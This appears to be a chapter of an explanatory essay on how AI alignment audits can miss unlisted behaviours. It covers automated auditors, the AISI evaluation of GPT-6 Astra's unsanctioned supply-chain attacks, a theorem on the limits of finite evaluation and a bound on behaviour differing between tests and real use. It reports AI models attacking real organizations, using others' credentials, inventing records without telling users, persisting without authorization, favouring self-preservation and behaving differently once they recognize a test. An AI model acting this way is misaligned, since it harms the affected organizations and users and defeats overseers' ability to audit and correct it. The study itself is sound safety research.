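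More prompts also don't help an investigator that misreads the replies. One target became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. Similarly, language models in the rule-discovery games often didn't find the right rule even after running the right test.

The researchers also scanned 11,060 investigation records for behaviors other than the 14 hidden ones. In about a fifth of the records, the target finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message as well. They traced this to faulty training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The open-ended search of existing records thus found an unlisted behavior, although a very common one. The scan flagged other oddities too, but none recurred in even 1% of about 17,000 further samples. The researchers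 reasonably concluded that these may have been chance artifacts, but a goal that rarely affects behavior could produce the same results.

### Where the scenarios come from

Anthropic's own audits use many more scenarios than Petri's default set. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a page of notes on the company's method, an investigator model holds 2,300 sessions with each model, about two for each of roughly 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions, and a judge scores each session on about 30 dimensions. If a behavior appears in 10% of attempts at one scenario, two attempts would miss it 81% of the time. The actual miss rate should be lower because the investigator can restart conversations within a session.

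Other audits repeat a few scenarios many times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits for four behaviors in 16 scenarios, with 20 audits of each. For one model, every case of unauthorized persistence occurred in a single scenario. Without that scenario, the measured rate would have been zero, and nothing in the other 300 audits would have suggested that anything was missing.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, or about 24 scenarios per behavior. They chose the behaviors from documented incidents, theoretical work, experience with adversarial testing and developers' safety reports. They warn that in-house testers tend to favor harm categories that developers created.

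In Petrova and Burden's results, models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on the others, so they might also do well on behaviors that aren't on the list. But models that scored higher on self-preservation tended to score lower overall. If Petrova and Burden had left self-preservation out, a prediction about it based on the other 36 behaviors would have been wrong, and the same could be true of an unlisted behavior.

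Petrova and Burden used Petri to help write their scenarios, and both the Beam audits and the British government's tests described below run on versions of it. The scenarios differ, but because the audits share a tool, clean results from several of them are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be, as with five people who work from one list of features.

Some newer methods rely less on invented scenarios. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit partway through a real coding session, so the audit includes details of real work that nobody thought to list. The audit still depends on what the auditor does next, and the paper lists the auditor's inconsistency and limited set of actions among its limitations. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise concludes that what an automated auditor elicits can depend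 on the background material it receives.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change the task and environment, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding reveals a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company builds a new test to cover it. OpenAI can therefore add tests without waiting for an accident, but only for the kinds of behavior that the auditor agents happen to explore.

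### An evaluation built around known incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI models attacked real organizations or software projects when they were supposed to be completing security exercises. The UK government's AI Security Institute then tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do something similar. *Evaluating whether GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through outside software that the target relies on.

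The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios and told it what kinds were likely to produce the behavior. They studied in detail the 10 in which Astra misbehaved most often in early testing, and used the other 90 to measure behavior across the whole range of scenarios. They ran each scenario five times in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra carried out the most serious form of the behavior in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

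The 100 scenarios differ, but they all come from the same instructions. Each one gives the model a difficult security exercise, and most begin with a summary of failed attempts. The 29% therefore measures Astra's behavior in a kind of situation the researchers already had reason to worry about. It isn't an estimate of how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use, and it provides very little evidence about other kinds of misbehavior.

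In the 10 selected scenarios, adding one sentence saying that everything not listed was out of scope reduced the most serious behavior from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra would have looked much safer if the original instructions had included that sentence. The researchers also wrote a separate set of scenarios without the summary of earlier attempts, and saw a wider range of unauthorized actions.

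Souly and colleagues name coverage as a main remaining limitation. They tested a limited number of scenarios for one type of behavior and consider it very unlikely that they found every relevant kind. They are working on ways to gain confidence that an evaluation has covered more of the possible scenarios and behaviors.

After an incident during its own testing, the institute ran the same evaluation on Anthropic's Mythos 5 to find out whether the behavior was isolated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In both cases, the behavior was listed because a model had already done it outside a simulation.

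### What a finite evaluation leaves open

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that good behavior in a finite evaluation can't establish what a system would do elsewhere. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all possible interactions with the system and $\mathcal{H}_E$ those that can occur in evaluation $E$. A hypothesis $\theta$ about the system's alignment determines $\pi_\theta(a \mid h,z)$, the probability of action $a$ after interaction $h$, given any signs $z$ that the system is under evaluation. The theorem has three assumptions:

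1. **Finite evaluation:** $\mathcal{H}_E$ is a finite part of $\mathcal{H}$.
2. **Conditional behavior:** under some hypotheses, the system responds to signs of evaluation.
3. **Hidden divergence:** two hypotheses predict the same behavior throughout $\mathcal{H}_E$ but different behavior somewhere outside it.

It follows that no test within $E$ can tell the two hypotheses apart, because both give every possible test record the same probability.

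The theorem depends almost entirely on hidden divergence. Its proof never uses the assumption that the system responds to signs of evaluation, and its conclusion holds for our mouse, which knows nothing about tests. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. Like Friedl and colleagues' proof, it shows that a misleading system is possible but not how often training produces one.

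Every audit satisfies the assumption of finite evaluation, but the assumption's effect depends on how the investigator chooses tests. If the investigator draws them at random from all the situations that occur in real use, those situations all belong to $\mathcal{H}_E$ before the draw, and the rule of three still holds. The theorem applies only to situations that the tests could never have included.

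Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a robot-like agent that crosses a bridge over lava. All 1,000 evaluation layouts have visible guardrails along the bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use do. An agent that relies on the guardrails can pass every test and then walk into the lava. Adding more tests with guardrails would not reveal the problem. If a coverage requirement listed guardrails as a factor, a single layout without them would expose it.

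### Goals triggered by the absence of testing

Suppose the mouse carries the cheese out only when nobody is testing it. "Under test" is then a factor with two settings, and full coverage would require trying both, but in every test the setting is "yes". Even if the investigator covers every combination of the other factors, runs long sequences or draws a million situations at random, the mouse will go to the cheese and stay there each time.

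The mouse can't respond to the absence of testing directly, however. It can only respond to what it observes, such as a camera above the maze. If the investigator hides the camera, a mouse that relied on it will behave as it does when alone. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behavior can differ:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;\mathbf{R})}$$

Here $\mathbf{R}$ is whether the system is in a test or in real use, with each equally likely, and $Z$ is everything the system observes. $I(Z;\mathbf{R})$ measures how much information $Z$ gives about $\mathbf{R}$, in nats (about 1.44 bits each). $V$ is the largest difference in the probability of any behavior between tests and real use.

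If the system's only clue about whether it is being tested is right 55% of the time in both settings, no behavior can be more than about 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. At 51%, the limit is about 2 points. If the system's observations reveal nothing about which setting it is in, behavior must be equally common in both, and the investigator has only the ordinary problem of running enough tests to see something rare.

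That point is hard to approach because $Z$ includes the tasks themselves as well as cameras and other obvious clues. A system could recognize real use from a request that no tester would write or a tool that works better than a simulated one. According to OpenAI, models are getting better at spotting inconsistencies, and an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

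Auditors can try to discard tests that the model recognized as tests, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* does, but this only works if they can detect the recognition. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes missed statements in which Astra identified its environment as simulated, because Astra reasoned differently from earlier models. Astra's stated reasons weren't always reliable either. In one case it miscounted a 64-character code as having 63 characters and cited the wrong length as evidence of a simulation.

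Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Astra sometimes justified unauthorized actions by arguing that its targets weren't real. OpenAI found that models that often reason about the evaluation respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Those tests overstated the problem, which is safer than understating it, but OpenAI could only learn this by comparing them with records of real use. If a goal appears only when there are no signs of testing, such records may be the first evidence of it, and the system may already have done some harm by then.

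### What developers claim

Developers usually report audit results as claims about how a model did on that audit. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioral audit, and in September it reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the same audit. Such claims can be accurate regardless of how the models behave in situations the audit doesn't cover.

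Anthropic went further in April, when it concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk." Supporting that conclusion requires evidence that the assessment would have caught a tendency nobody had listed. Redwood Research agrees with the main conclusions of Anthropic's report, largely because of prior expectations about such models, but argues that the report often relies on weak evidence for the assessment's reliability. The AuditBench results also suggest caution, since the success rate on its hardest models averaged only 22% across tools. But Anthropic's assessment relied on more than a single small investigator with a chat window, so that figure doesn't directly apply to it.

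A similar dispute followed when Google DeepMind concluded in its reports on the Gemini 4 models that they were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. In November, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research replied that the reports don't show that the risk of losing control of the models is low.

Both developers and outside evaluators acknowledge that audits leave some situations untested. When Anthropic evaluated OpenAI's models in 2025, it wrote that designing scenarios involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that a paper Anthropic published on November 13 criticized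 single-prompt tests because they may miss what happens as a conversation develops.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes listing the languages, jurisdictions and uses that each benchmark leaves out. It also proposes separate measures of how efficiently evaluators search for harms they have already described and how quickly they discover new categories of harm, two activities that audits tend to combine. The Astra evaluation was designed to search for harms already described. AuditBench comes closer to testing discovery because its investigator doesn't know which behavior it is looking for, although the researchers who built the benchmark knew what the behaviors were.
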